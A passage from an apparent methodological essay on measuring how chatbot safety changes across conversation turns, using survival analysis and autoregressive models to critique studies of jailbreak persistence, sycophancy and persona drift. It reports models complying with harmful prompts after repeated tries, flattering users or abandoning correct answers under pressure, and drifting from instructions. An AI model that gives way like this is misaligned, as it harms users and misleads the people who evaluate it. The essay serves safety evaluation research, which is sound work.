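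In total, 17.6% of the runs failed. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% per step after that. Playing a child multiplied the odds of failure at any step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, which would raise a hazard of 0.5% to about 4.2%. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, which covers 19,200 runs of the same task, reports a multiplier of 66.3 for playing a child and finds that seeing others' choices did raise the risk. The early spike appears in both data sets, but the sizes of these two effects differ between them.

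Neither experiment measures safety. The rules allowed the model to take the marshmallow at any time, and a model told to play a child who craves sweets may just be playing the part well. The experiments are more useful for showing that hazards can have very different shapes. Bogdanov and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had one concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B had one that peaked early and rose again near the end.

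### A constant hazard as the baseline

The simplest model gives every turn the same hazard h, so the chance of getting through t turns without a failure is (1 − h)ᵗ. A hazard of 2% leaves 67% of conversations without a failure after 20 turns and about half after 34. The 20 invented conversations had 7 failures in 68 turns at risk, which gives an estimated hazard of 10.3% per turn. A constant hazard of that size predicts 58% survival after five turns, compared with 52% in the table. With so few conversations, the difference could easily be chance.

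A constant hazard is a useful baseline because long conversations will contain more failures than short ones even if the model's safeguards don't weaken. To show that the safeguards weaken, testers need evidence that the hazard rises.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the constant-hazard baseline on agents that had to complete chains of dependent steps, such as keeping track of account balances or following hidden links. In 10,664 runs with nine models, success fell as the number of steps rose, and a constant hazard fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. It fitted badly in some of the other eight. On the hidden-link task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of two or four steps, in 87% of eight-step runs and in 13% of 16-step runs. A constant hazard that matches the 13% would predict only 60% at four steps and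 36% at eight.

The hazard has to be estimated from the steps up to and including the first error. Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, but bases this on accuracy per step, which fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Those figures include steps after the first error, and agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. With a constant hazard of 2% per step and no recovery, average accuracy in a 30-step run would fall from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten.

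Another difficulty is that Mittal's success rates come from separate tasks of different lengths, and the early steps of a long task may be harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving the model Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each of 100 arithmetic chains. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. After a further experiment, Zhao attributed most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary conversation, because the model doesn't see later messages in advance, but testers could reintroduce it by telling the model how long the conversation will be.

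### How mixed difficulty imitates adaptation

A hazard that falls over time may mean that the model becomes more resistant as an attack continues, or only that some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose testers send each of many harmful prompts repeatedly until the model complies. Half of the prompts succeed with probability 0.5 on every try, and the other half with probability 0.02. Most prompts in the first half soon succeed and leave the group at risk, so the remaining prompts are increasingly those with probability 0.02, and the hazard falls.

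| Try | Dangerous prompts among those remaining | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.05 |

The overall hazard falls by four-fifths in five tries, although no prompt's hazard changes. Demographers call these hidden differences in risk frailty.

Mixing can even hide a model that is getting worse. If the hazard rises at the second try from 0.50 to 0.60 for the dangerous prompts and from 0.02 to 0.03 for the others, the overall hazard still falls, from 0.26 to 0.22. Zhao proves a general version of this for curves that relate an agent's success to the length of its tasks. Constant or rising hazards within each task can produce the same curves as declining hazards if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Such curves therefore can't establish Toby Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' hazards decline as a task goes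 on, which revised his 2025 proposal that the hazard is constant.

Mittal's projections appear to show the same effect. They are supposed to follow from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, which would give a success rate of about 2% after eight steps (0.61⁸), but the published figures are 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. These figures imply a hazard of about 10% per step at first and 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100. Averaging over very unequal models and tasks would produce such a fall.

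Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating each prompt verbatim until the model complied or had received it ten times. Phi-3 Mini had still not complied with 57% of the prompts after five tries and 48% after ten. Its average hazard was therefore 10.6% per try over the first five tries and 3.4% over the next five. The hazards of the other two models were low and roughly constant.

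The meaning of this decline depends on whether Topol cleared the conversation between tries, which is unclear from the paper. The procedure begins with a fresh conversation for each model and prompt and ends with an instruction to repeat, but the repetition may or may not include the fresh start. Topol later suggests context resets as a defence, which would make more sense if the earlier tries had stayed in the context.

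If Topol did clear the conversation, Phi-3 Mini received identical input each time. Each prompt's hazard was then constant, and only mixed difficulty or chance can explain the decline. If earlier refusals remained in the conversation, they may also have made further refusals more likely. In either case, mixed difficulty alone could produce the numbers. If 42% of the prompts had a hazard of 0.36 and the rest had one of 0.02, 57% would remain without a failure after five tries and 48% after ten, as observed. Many other combinations would fit too, so this doesn't prove what happened, but the prompts certainly differed. Only 20% of those asking for misinformation remained after ten tries, compared with 75% of those about illegal activities. The hazard also fell within each of Topol's three categories, though with 20 prompts per category, the later tries contain very few first failures.

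Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. In the example with hazards of 0.5 and 0.02, the average chance of failure on one try is 26%. If all prompts were equally dangerous, two independent first tries of the same prompt would both fail 6.8% of the time (0.26²). In the example, both would fail 12.5% of the time, because the failures cluster in the dangerous half of the prompts. Testers could also send each prompt ten times in fresh conversations, without stopping at the first failure, and ten times in one continuing conversation. The fresh conversations would show how much the prompts differ, and any remaining difference between the two conditions would come from the conversation history.

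*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines "time" as the number of responses a model generates before one is unsafe. It uses survival analysis because unsafe responses may be too rare to appear at all. This is a good measure of what a persistent user could obtain by trying again, but not of how safety changes within a conversation.

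Mixed difficulty could also explain some of the early spike in the marshmallow experiments, since the spike shrank when Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas. With about 165 runs for each combination of model and conditions, they could check whether the hazard also falls within each combination. The late rise for Llama 3.1 8B needs another explanation, because mixing constant hazards can only make the overall hazard fall. The model read at every step how many of the 20 minutes had passed, and it may have been responding to that number rather than to the length of its history.

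### Does gradual drift protect a conversation?

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the most ambitious use of survival analysis on conversations so far. It analysed 36,951 turns from nine models. In each conversation, the model had answered an exam-style question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-ups challenging the answer, drawn from fixed templates that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that most people disagree. The first wrong answer counted as the failure. This tests consistency under pressure, and it covers safety only where a wrong answer is dangerous.

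Their best models reached a concordance of 0.874. Concordance is the share of conversation pairs for which a model correctly ranks which failed first, counting only pairs where that order is known. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.874 is high. The predictors included the identity of the AI model and the subject and difficulty of the question, so part of this accuracy comes from information available in advance about which conversations were fragile.

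The other main predictors measured drift, or how much the user's messages differed in meaning. Li and colleagues converted each message into a vector and calculated the distance between consecutive messages. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances. They report that an abrupt shift from one message to the next greatly raises the hazard, while cumulative drift is "genuinely protective". There are good reasons to doubt these findings, though they would be useful to chatbot designers if true.

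A sum of distances grows with every turn. Suppose that each message adds 0.5 to the total, that drift has no effect on failure, and that recording stops at the first wrong answer. A conversation that fails at the second follow-up then has a total of 1.0, and one that survives all eight has a total of 4.0. An analyst who uses these totals to predict survival will find that drift appears to make conversations last longer, because longer conversations accumulate larger totals.

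Li and colleagues estimated the effect of drift with two of their three kinds of model, Cox models and accelerated failure time models, and only the latter are exposed to this problem. The Cox models, which estimate how much each predictor multiplies the hazard, use the drift up to the current turn and compare conversations that have reached the same turn. The accelerated failure time models, which predict the failure time itself, use a single value of each predictor to summarise a whole conversation. These models have the concordance of 0.874, and one of them also has an average prediction error of 0.000 at the eighth follow-up. No real forecast is that accurate, so information about the outcome probably leaked through either the predictors or the scoring.

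*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of AI assistants, avoids a similar problem by measuring a task's length from a reference solution. Counting the assistant's actions would be a poor measure, because a failing assistant may keep repeating actions until it reaches the limit.

Cumulative drift also looks protective in the Cox models, and Li and colleagues treat the agreement as confirmation. But differences in difficulty between questions can mislead a Cox model too. For example, half of the questions might be fragile while the other half never fail. If a large shift makes 60% of the fragile ones fail and a small shift makes 10% fail, then 29% of the surviving conversations are fragile after a large shift, compared with 47% after a small one. If the same next message then makes 30% of the remaining fragile conversations fail in both groups, the hazard is 9% after the large shift and 14% after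 the small one. The large shift looks protective because it has already removed more of the fragile conversations. One of the Cox models includes a frailty term that should absorb some of this bias, but the version that estimates the effect of drift separately for each AI model leaves it out.

Li and colleagues' survival curves are also hard to reconcile with a protective effect of cumulative drift. They describe the conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 or more. The accompanying table suggests that they may instead have sorted conversations by predicted risk. If the description is right, conversations with the most drift failed sooner. That could still be consistent with the Cox results, which compare conversations whose latest shift was equally large. But cumulative drift can't grow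 without shifts, so a designer can't add the supposed protection without also adding the risk that comes with each shift.

For a fair test, testers could write several versions of the same conversation in advance, keeping all the earlier answers correct and varying only the drift between the user's messages. Each version would end with the same challenge. Because every conversation would reach that challenge, neither conversation length nor the loss of fragile questions could affect the comparison.

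Li and colleagues also turned one of their models into an alarm that goes off when the predicted risk of failure in the next two turns passes a threshold. In a test on 140 conversations, it went off before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also went off in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. It did better than a simpler alarm based on drift alone, for which the figures were 62% and 32%. With only 52 conversations that did not fail, however, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. Failures were also unusually common in the test. About 87% of the test conversations with an alarm went on to fail, but if only 1% of conversations failed in normal use, that share would drop to about 4%.

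### Recovery and repeated failures

A first-failure analysis ignores everything after the first unsafe reply. This makes sense if the harm is irreversible, as it may be when a model gives instructions for a weapon. But a chatbot that briefly supports a user's delusion and then corrects itself has done less harm than one that supports the delusion for the rest of the conversation.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) measures both the first failure and what follows. Its test, SYCON-Bench, contains 500 five-turn conversations in which users press a model to abandon a position, accept a stereotype or agree to a false claim. The paper reports turn of flip, the average number of turns a model holds its position before first giving way, and number of flips, how often it changes sides. In the debates, Qwen2.5-72B held its position for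 an average of 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 turns and flipped 2.63 times. Five turns allow at most four flips, so an average of 2.63 means that the smaller model returned to its original position at least 0.8 times per conversation on average, which a survival curve would not show because it records only the first failure.

Conversations without a flip appear to count as five turns. If so, turn of flip is a restricted mean, which is a legitimate summary when every conversation has the same length. But a score of 4.90 can't show whether the model would hold out for ten turns or a hundred, and scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. The number of flips can't distinguish a model that gives way at turn 1 and never recovers from one that never gives way, since both have zero flips.

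In the debates, the user repeats the same disagreement word for word, so harder messages can't explain a change in the hazard. In the other two settings, each turn brings a different kind of argument, so a high hazard at turn 4 may only mean that the fourth argument is persuasive. *FIGS* (2026), a newer sycophancy test, also objects that SYCON-Bench never gives the model a valid reason to change its mind, so a merely stubborn model would get an excellent score.

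To model recovery, analysts can estimate the chance of an unsafe reply after a safe one and the chance of a safe reply after an unsafe one at each turn. Each estimate needs only a logistic regression on the turns that follow the relevant kind of reply. The second probability matters because chatbots with identical survival curves can differ in how often they give unsafe replies. In an invented example, two chatbots both have a 5% chance of failing after a safe reply, so 64% of their 20-turn conversations contain at least one failure. If one recovers from an unsafe reply half of the time and the other only 5% of the time, about 9% of the first chatbot's replies at turn 20 are unsafe, compared with 44% of the second's.

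## Carry-over between turns and dynamic structural equation models

A chatbot that has just given an unsafe reply may be more likely to give another, because the unsafe reply is now part of the text it reads. With pass/fail scores, analysts can measure this by comparing the chance of failure after an unsafe reply with the chance after a safe one. With graded scores, they can estimate how much of one reply's departure from the norm carries over to the next.

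### How long a lapse lasts

The simplest model of carry-over is the first-order autoregressive model. For one conversation, it is:

yₜ − μ = φ × (yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Here yₜ is the safety score at turn t, μ is the conversation's norm (its long-run average), φ is the autoregressive effect, and eₜ is new random noise at each turn. If the norm is 80, one reply scores 60, and there is no noise after that, the scores recover as follows.

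| Turns after the lapse | Score if φ = 0.2 | Score if φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 76 | 64 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 77.9 |

With φ at 0.2, the 20-point lapse has almost disappeared after two turns, whereas with φ at 0.8, about half of it remains after three. Including the lapse itself, the shortfall summed over all turns is 20 / (1 − φ), which is 25 points when φ is 0.2 and 100 points when φ is 0.8.

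If φ is 0, each score is independent of the last. If φ is 1, the scores never return to a norm after a disturbance. If φ is negative, the chatbot overcorrects, so an unusually good reply tends to follow an unusually bad one. φ describes only how quickly the scores return to the norm, so a chatbot with a dangerous norm, such as 30, can still return to it very quickly.

### From one conversation to many

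Asparouhov, Hamaker and Muthén (2017), in *Dynamic Structural Equation Models*, combine this time-series model with a multilevel model. In its basic form, DSEM gives each conversation i its own norm, carry-over and noise:

yᵢₜ = μᵢ + φᵢ × (yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − μᵢ) + eᵢₜ

The variance of eᵢₜ also differs between conversations. As in a growth curve model, the analyst treats these quantities as draws from a population and estimates their averages, spreads and correlations. A negative correlation between μᵢ and φᵢ, for example, would mean that conversations with lower safety scores tend to recover more slowly. The "structural equation" part allows several measurements of the same thing, so an analyst could use three judges' scores as indicators of one underlying safety level. One judge's mistake then doesn't count as a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

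DSEM can also include cross-lagged effects, in which one party's earlier behaviour predicts the other's later behaviour. With all scores measured from the conversation's norms, the equations are:

modelₜ = φ_M × modelₜ₋₁ + b × userₜ₋₁ + noise
userₜ = φ_U × userₜ₋₁ + c × modelₜ₋₁ + noise

The coefficient b measures the user's influence on the model, and c the model's influence on the user. These equations suit two people who fill in a questionnaire at the same moment. In a conversation, the user's message at turn t comes before the reply at turn t, so the first equation leaves out the message the model is answering. Adding userₜ to that equation fixes this, and DSEM allows such same-turn effects.

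Asparouhov and colleagues estimate the model with Bayesian methods. The analyst chooses prior distributions, often very wide ones, for the unknown quantities. The software draws plausible values for one group of unknowns (such as the norms) at a time, given the data and the current values of the others. After many rounds, the draws show which values are compatible with the data. The software also draws values for unscored turns, so a conversation with gaps can stay in the analysis.

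Turn 1 has no previous score, so the software must assign a distribution to the missing score. The choice of distribution hardly matters in series of 30 or more turns but can slightly affect the estimates in series shorter than 20 turns, and many conversation tests are that short.

### Pass/fail scores

For pass/fail scores, DSEM assumes a continuous quantity behind each score and counts the reply as a failure when that quantity exceeds a threshold. The chance of failure is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the conversation's norm plus any carried-over deviation. A norm of −2 gives a 2.3% chance of failure. If something at turn 8 raises z by 1.5, the chance rises to 31%. With φ at 0.8, it falls to 21% at turn 9 and 15% at turn 10. With φ at 0.2, it falls to 4.5% at turn 9.

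The 2017 version of Mplus, the authors' software, could not regress the quantity behind a pass/fail score on its own previous value, so analysts had to add a separate hidden variable that carries over from turn to turn. The hidden risk then persists, but the actual result has no effect on later turns. Two replies sampled from the same history, one safe and one unsafe, would lead to the same predicted risk at the next turn. This is unrealistic for a language model, which takes its previous reply as input. An analyst who thinks that unsafe replies themselves cause further failures should include the previous reply's actual score as a predictor.

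### Even spacing and stable norms

The model assumes that neighbouring scores are equally spaced. Unevenly timed phone prompts violate this assumption, because a carry-over of 0.5 over one hour becomes 0.25 over two. Asparouhov and colleagues solve this by dividing time into short, equal steps and treating the steps without a prompt as missing data. Turns are evenly spaced if the analyst counts them, and a language model's input doesn't show whether the user took a minute or a day to answer unless it includes timestamps. But a user may well calm down overnight, so their carry-over can depend on clock time. If the score for turn 8 is missing, the analyst should leave a gap instead of treating turn 9 as the successor of turn 7.

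The basic model also assumes stationarity, so it cannot represent a trend. An analyst who expects a gradual decline can replace the fixed norm with a straight line, and φ then describes how deviations from that line carry over. For scripted tests, another version of DSEM estimates a separate effect for each turn number, shared by all conversations. This version can account for an especially hard message at turn 14 without assuming any shape for the trend. It would make little sense for logs, where the message at turn 14 differs from one conversation to the next.

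A common shortcut is to regress each raw score on the previous raw score and the turn number. The coefficient for turn number then differs from the trend, because part of each change carries over into the next score. If that coefficient is −0.5 and φ, the coefficient for the previous score, is 0.5, scores eventually fall by 1 point per turn (−0.5 / (1 − 0.5)).

The way a score is calculated can also create carry-over. Among the 66 measures that Schessl calculated for real conversations, the average autocorrelation ranged from −0.39 for a measure of change between turns to 0.92 for a running total, which includes every earlier turn. Even if single scores are independent, their averages over the last five turns have an autocorrelation of 0.8, because neighbouring averages share four of their five scores. Analysts should therefore estimate carry-over from scores that each describe one reply.

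### Why short conversations hide carry-over

Estimates of φ from short series are too low on average. The analyst doesn't know the true norm and has to replace it with the average of the same few scores. With only two scores, one is always as far above their average as the other is below it, so they look like perfect opposites even if they are unrelated. Longer series weaken this effect but don't remove it. In a single series of T turns, the bias is approximately:

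−(1 + 3φ) / T

If the true φ is 0.3, the estimate averages about 0.2 with 20 turns and 0.11 with ten.

When an analyst pools many short conversations and subtracts each one's own average, the bias is about −(1 + φ) / (T − 1). Economists call this Nickell's bias. Adding more conversations doesn't reduce it, so 10,000 ten-turn conversations with no carry-over would yield a precise but wrong estimate of about −0.11. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of people's repeated sessions with an AI, is exposed to this bias because it removes each participant's average in a short series of sessions and then estimates how one session's ratings predict the next.

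To address this, DSEM uses latent centring, which treats the true norm as unknown and estimates it together with φ. Asparouhov and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data with a true φ of 0.3.

| Time points | Individuals | Bias with observed averages | Bias with latent centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | −0.140 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 50 | −0.070 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.029 | 0.000 |
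| 100 | 100 | −0.014 | −0.001 |

Latent centring nearly eliminates the bias in the average φ, even with ten time points. The estimate of φ for any single conversation remains very uncertain, because a short conversation provides little information. Latent centring also doesn't help if the model leaves out a trend or a level of grouping, as with the Leuven students whose bad days looked like carry-over.

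Latent centring also does not correct for random judging errors. If true safety has a carry-over of 0.6 but a third of the variation in scores is judging error, neighbouring scores correlate at only 0.4. A DSEM with a separate term for measurement error can detect the judging error from more distant turns. Scores two turns apart would correlate at 0.24, whereas error-free scores with a carry-over of 0.4 would correlate at 0.16. Distinguishing 0.24 from 0.16 takes a lot of data, so it may be easier to have several judges score each reply.

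### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre and colleagues argue that models' drift from their instructions levels off, and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user pushed increasingly hard for informality. Reminders at turns 3 and 6 repeated the rules. In the other experiment, models played customers in τ-bench, a simulation of shopping and airline service, with reminders at turns 4 and 7.

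At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same history. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. They then regressed the change in divergence on its current level:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ + noise

A negative b means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium as −a / b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. These figures evidently come from the rewriting task, since this model's average divergence in τ-bench was 5.8.

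This regression is the autoregressive model in another form, with b equal to φ − 1. If each turn's divergence is independent noise around a fixed level, φ is 0 and b is −1. This value of b looks like a strong restoring force, although nothing carries over between turns and there is no accumulated drift to reverse.

A negative slope can't show that drift levels off, because steady growth with noise also produces one. An unusually high value at one turn is usually followed by a less unusual one. For example, the divergence might start at 10, rise by 1 every turn without limit, and have independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. Over eight turns, the regression would typically give a slope of roughly −0.9 and an equilibrium of about 14, but the expected divergence is already 17 at turn 8 and would be 29 at turn 20.

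Five of the six published slopes are between −0.96 and −1.43. Independent noise over eight turns would give about −1.14 on average, so these estimates show little sign of carry-over. The sixth slope, −2.44, produced the equilibrium of 17.6. It implies a φ of −1.44, which would turn a deviation of 1 into −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0, with the swings growing each turn and never settling.

The more likely explanation is that the estimate is very imprecise. Each regression seems to use only seven points, because an eight-turn trajectory contains seven changes and the published rank correlations are all values that seven pairs of numbers can produce. If so, the standard error of the −2.44 slope is about 1.0. Reminders also didn't lower every equilibrium, since Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

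The other evidence in the paper is more persuasive. Divergence stayed within a limited range in the rewriting task even though the user's demands became harder to reconcile with the rules. In τ-bench, reminders reduced average divergence by 6–12%, and a judge's ratings of how well the models stuck to their roles and goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale. So reminders probably help, but eight turns are too few to establish a long-run limit, and divergence from GPT-4.1 does not measure safety. If a long history led both models to the same bad behaviour, the divergence between them would stay flat.

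Researchers could test for a limit by running much longer conversations and estimating a trend and carry-over together. They could also push some conversations far from their usual level and check whether they return to it.

### Models that read the whole history

In a first-order autoregressive model, earlier turns affect the next score only through the most recent score. A language model normally reads the whole conversation, so an unsafe reply at turn 3 can influence turn 20 directly, even if all the replies in between were safe.

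Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested how far back this influence reaches. They gave three open models 20-turn conversations made of similar questions and recorded whether each answer was a refusal, a factual error or an agreement with the user for the wrong reasons (sycophancy). For yes-or-no behaviour, the equivalent of φ is the chance of the behaviour when the previous answer showed it minus the chance when the previous answer did not. It was 0.57 and 0.59 for refusals on two sets of questions, 0.33 and 0.14 for sycophancy, and 0.12 and 0.13 for factual errors. The previous answer best predicted the next one, but the answers two and three turns back also helped.

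When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that adjacent ones were unrelated, the refusal figures fell to 0.09 and 0.04. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. But similar questions also tend to be similarly harmful, so a model could refuse several in a row without being influenced by its earlier refusals. If a model refused 90% of questions in half the conversations and 50% in the other half, pooling the conversations would give an apparent carry-over of 0.19 even if each answer within a conversation were independent of the earlier ones.

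The researchers addressed this by comparing answers to the same question after different previous answers, using only Llama 3.1 8B. This gave an effect for refusal of 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.05 on the other. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which averaged three models and used a broader selection of questions. Still, they suggest that much of the original persistence came from the questions. More of the effect remained for sycophancy, at 0.20 and 0.13.

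*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the wider history matters, because the experimenters set the share of errors in the earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate most models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so carry-over isn't inevitable when a model's context contains its earlier mistakes.

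Carry-over can also depend on the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared 36-turn dialogues in which nine models read either their own earlier answers or the correct ones. Under one overly detailed prompt, quality declined within ten turns when models read their own answers but stayed flat when they read the correct ones. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff that it handled correctly when given the correct history. Across all prompts, the correct history made no significant difference, so an average φ over all prompts would hide the difference found under the detailed prompt.

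A DSEM can include scores from two or three turns back, or the share of earlier replies that were unsafe. If these still help predict the current score after the analyst accounts for the previous score and stable differences between conversations, the first-order model is too simple.

### The latest message or the previous state

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues investigated whether a model's behaviour depends more on the latest user message or on its own previous state. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in three open models' internal activity that separates their normal assistant persona from other characters. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this direction when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

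The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position along this axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

The regression they describe doesn't include the previous position, so it can't compare the two influences. The latest message is also a clue to the kind of conversation, such as one about grief or one about a software bug. Suppose the kind of conversation accounts for three-quarters of the variation in position, and the rest depends only on the previous reply. The latest message could then explain 75% of the variation in position and almost none of the change, even if its exact wording had no effect. A better analysis would predict the position from both the latest message and the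 previous position.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the previous state. The models first answered an unrelated question while playing one of 275 roles, and then received one of 440 harmful questions. Every opening was followed by the same harmful questions, so the latest message can't explain why some openings led to more harmful answers than others. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second tended to be harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the role instruction stayed in the conversation and may have affected both replies directly. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

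### Feedback between users and models

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated cross-lagged effects between users and models. They had 530 people talk to four versions of an AI model, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. A judge scored every message for sycophancy. The table gives the expected rise in one party's score at the next turn when the other party's score is one point higher.

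| Direction | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| User to model | 0.151 | −0.084 |

In conversations with real people, sycophancy from either side predicted more sycophancy from the other. With simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A safety test that relies on simulated users could therefore miss mutual escalation that occurs with real people.

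About 90% of human scores were at the bottom of the ten-point scale, so the estimates for humans depend on a small minority of messages. The analysis included only conversations with at least three user turns, and most were short. Kirk and colleagues allowed the average level of sycophancy to differ between people and conversations, but assumed that the strength of carry-over was the same for all of them. If a user message and the model's reply share a turn number, the user-to-model effect leaves out the message the model is answering.

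Mutual reinforcement doesn't necessarily lead to runaway escalation. If both parties have the same autoregressive effect φ, a joint disturbance is eventually multiplied by φ + √(bc) each turn, where b and c are the two cross-lagged effects. Escalation would sustain itself only if this factor reached 1. With the human estimates and an assumed φ of 0.3, the factor is about 0.39, so the disturbance soon fades.

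Influence between a user and a chatbot can also be very unequal. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on controversial topics with 266 people, most of whom debated with a chatbot while a control group read a fixed statement. The people's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs, especially when it had personal information about them. In an autoregressive model, the user's position would then act as the chatbot's norm. If the gap between them shrinks by 20% per turn, a five-point gap falls to 1.6 points after five turns. A fixed norm for each chatbot would miss this, because where the chatbot settles depends on the user.

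In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such settling points in 20-turn debates between language models. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations ended in a region of style and content typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them. When different models debated, some, such as Claude Haiku, pulled their partners strongly towards their own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A simulated user built on a dominant model might therefore change the behaviour of the chatbot under test.

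One of Ko and Geiping's measures overstates the separation between models. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance already includes both models' spreads, so the ratio can't fall below 1 and equals 2 for two identical sets of endpoints. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence, but they don't show whether a conversation pushed away from its usual region would return. The study also measured style and content, so a stable region could be safe or unsafe.

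Studies that use conversation logs to estimate how a model's reply affects the user have to account for the user's state before the reply. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examine the user's next message after the model gives explanations, hints or feedback, taking into account how engaged the user already was. They use 128,569 real conversations about coding and writing. If engaged users invite more explanations, the explanations would otherwise look more effective than they are. Chen and colleagues don't interpret the remaining associations as causal, since users may differ in ways that the labels miss.

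### Rerunning a conversation with one turn altered

A lagged effect can come from something that influences several turns. If a user becomes distressed at turn 8 and stays distressed through turn 11, all four replies may be worse than usual. A regression would show carry-over even if no reply affected the next. Adding a distress score solves this only if the score captures everything about the user's state that affected the model.

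Testers can avoid the problem by rerunning the conversation from two histories that differ in only one reply, as described earlier. The model itself should have been able to write either version of that reply.

Reruns also show how the effect changes over time without assuming that it shrinks by a constant factor. In an invented example, an unsafe reply at turn 8 raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points at turn 9, 8 points at turn 10, and 7 points at both turns 11 and 12. A first-order model fitted to the first two differences would predict about 3 points at turn 11 and 1 point at turn 12, so it would underestimate the lasting effect of an unsafe reply that stays in the history.

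Testers can keep the later user messages fixed to measure how the model responds to its own earlier reply. If they instead let a user simulator react to that reply, the measurement also includes the reply's indirect effect through what the user says next. The results of *PRISM-X* are a reason to check this indirect effect with real people.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, tested which user messages contributed to unsafe conversations. They replaced one message, or part of one, with neutral text and regenerated the model's replies while keeping the other user messages. If a score for unsafe behaviour fell by at least 0.40, they counted this as strong evidence that the replaced text had contributed. They first checked that an unaltered rerun reproduced the original conversation exactly, so that differences in the computation wouldn't be mistaken for an effect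 of the edit.

In 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations in their main data set, no single passage passed the test. Some of these conversations may not have been unsafe, since two human annotators both confirmed the verdict in only 42% of the ones they checked, compared with 84% of the cases with strong evidence. But altering one turn can also miss a real cause. If either of two earlier messages would have been enough to produce the failure, testers would have to replace both to see a change.

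In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing the record of an AI agent's work affects a model that continues from it. They stopped agents after a mistake, restored the exact state of the task and let another model continue from different versions of the record. When they added a truthful note about the error and the correct value, the model got 66% of the next targets right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. This comparison is important because adding any text might change the model's behaviour. When they rewrote the record as if the agent had entered the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original record.

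A second experiment varied both the recorded history and the actual state of a database. A message saying that an update had succeeded lowered the success rate from 45% to 28% when the update was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the update was there. The history and the actual state can also differ in a chat, because deleting an unsafe reply from the history doesn't undo what the user has already believed or done.

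Reruns are better for finding out whether one reply causes later failures, if testers can restore the original conditions. Lagged models are more useful for logs of real users, whose reactions nobody can replay, and for forecasting, where a reliable association is enough even if its cause is unknown. Testers can also use lagged models to identify which turns are worth rerunning.

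## Change points and running monitors

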